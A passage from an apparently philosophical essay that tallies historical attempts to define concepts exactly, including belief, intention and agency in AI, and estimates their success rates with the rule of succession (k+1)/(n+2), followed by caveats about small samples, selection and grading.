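| Logical tests for the mental | 7 | Yes | Abandoned |
| Mental content | 7 | Yes | Stalled |
| Belief and desire inferred from choices | 7 | Yes | Adopted for a narrower use |
| Belief in language models | 7 | Yes | Stalled |
| Intentional action | 8 | Yes | Stalled |
| Intention as commitment | 8 | Yes | Adopted for a narrower use |
| Agency, intention and goals in AI | 8 | Yes | Stalled |

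A strict count includes only "adopted", which gives one success in 17. A lenient count adds "adopted for a narrower use", which gives five.

For intentional concepts, the strict count is zero out of ten. It would be rash to conclude that such attempts never succeed, so it is better to use a formula that never gives exactly 0% or 100%. After *k* successes in *n* attempts, it estimates the probability that the next attempt will succeed as

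(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

The formula is correct if the next attempt is like the earlier ones and if, before seeing any of them, we considered every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. Carnap's function gave the same rule for black ravens in section 4. With no attempts, the formula gives 1/2.

| Group | Attempts | Strict successes | Strict estimate | Lenient successes | Lenient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
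| All concepts | 17 | 1 | 2/19, or 11% | 5 | 6/19, or 32% |
| Intentional concepts | 10 | 0 | 1/12, or 8% | 3 | 4/12, or 33% |
| Other concepts | 7 | 1 | 2/9, or 22% | 2 | 3/9, or 33% |

Intentional concepts look harder than the others on the strict count, but the whole difference comes from one success, causal graphs. A single success placed at random among the 17 cases would fall outside the intentional group 41% of the time. The lenient count shows no difference. These cases therefore give little support to the idea that concepts about minds are especially hard to make exact. Any case for that idea must rest on the reasons for the individual failures, such as the problem of error in section 7.

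The lenient estimate of 33% for intentional concepts is probably too generous for alignment researchers who want to find out what a trained network is aiming for, which is the purpose they care about most. All three successes behind that estimate left the original question open, so the strict count is more relevant. Even 8% might be enough for someone who thinks one success would justify many failures.

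### Why these numbers are only an illustration

Ten attempts are very few. Even if 20% of attempts to define intentional concepts succeeded, all ten would fail about 11% of the time. This calculation assumes the attempts are independent, which they are not. The definitions of actual causation and the recent definitions of agency use the same kind of causal model, so a weakness in those models would affect both. Researchers who look for beliefs in language models face much the same difficulty as the philosophers who tried to explain mental content. The 17 cases therefore contain less information than 17 unrelated ones would.

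The concepts are also hand-picked, and small changes to the selection can shift the estimate. Section 3 described Tarski's definition of logical consequence for comparison but did not grade it. It clearly meets the test for "adopted", and including it would raise the strict estimate for all concepts from 11% to 15%. Section 9 lists ten more concepts outside the table that could reasonably count as adopted, such as computation and probability. Adding those ten to the original 17 would give a strict estimate of 41%. But combining a list of failures with a list of successes doesn't produce a fair sample, because the result depends mostly on how many cases we take from each.

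"Stalled" may not be a final result either, as the history of probability in section 9 shows. The work on belief in language models and the definitions of agency and goals are too recent to judge. Leaving them out raises the estimates for intentional concepts to 10% on the strict count and 40% on the lenient one.

Some grades were close calls. Confirmation could have counted as stalled, and actual causation as adopted for a narrower use. Depending on how we grade these two, the lenient estimate for all concepts ranges from 26% to 37%.

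The formula depends on how we describe the outcomes, just as Carnap's results for ravens depended on whether the language had a word for "large". If we start by treating all four outcomes alike, instead of only the two outcomes of success and failure, the probability of each is its count plus 1, divided by *n* + 4. For all concepts, this gives 10% for "adopted" and 33% for the two kinds of adoption together. These are close to the original estimates, so the choice makes little difference here.

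The choice of what counts as one attempt matters much more. The table counts lines of work, so belief appears several times. If we instead counted concepts and gave each one its best grade, the ten intentional cases would become five: knowledge, belief and desire, mental content, intention, and agency. Three of these have a definition that some field has adopted for a narrower use, so the lenient estimate would rise from 33% to 57%, even though the historical record is the same.
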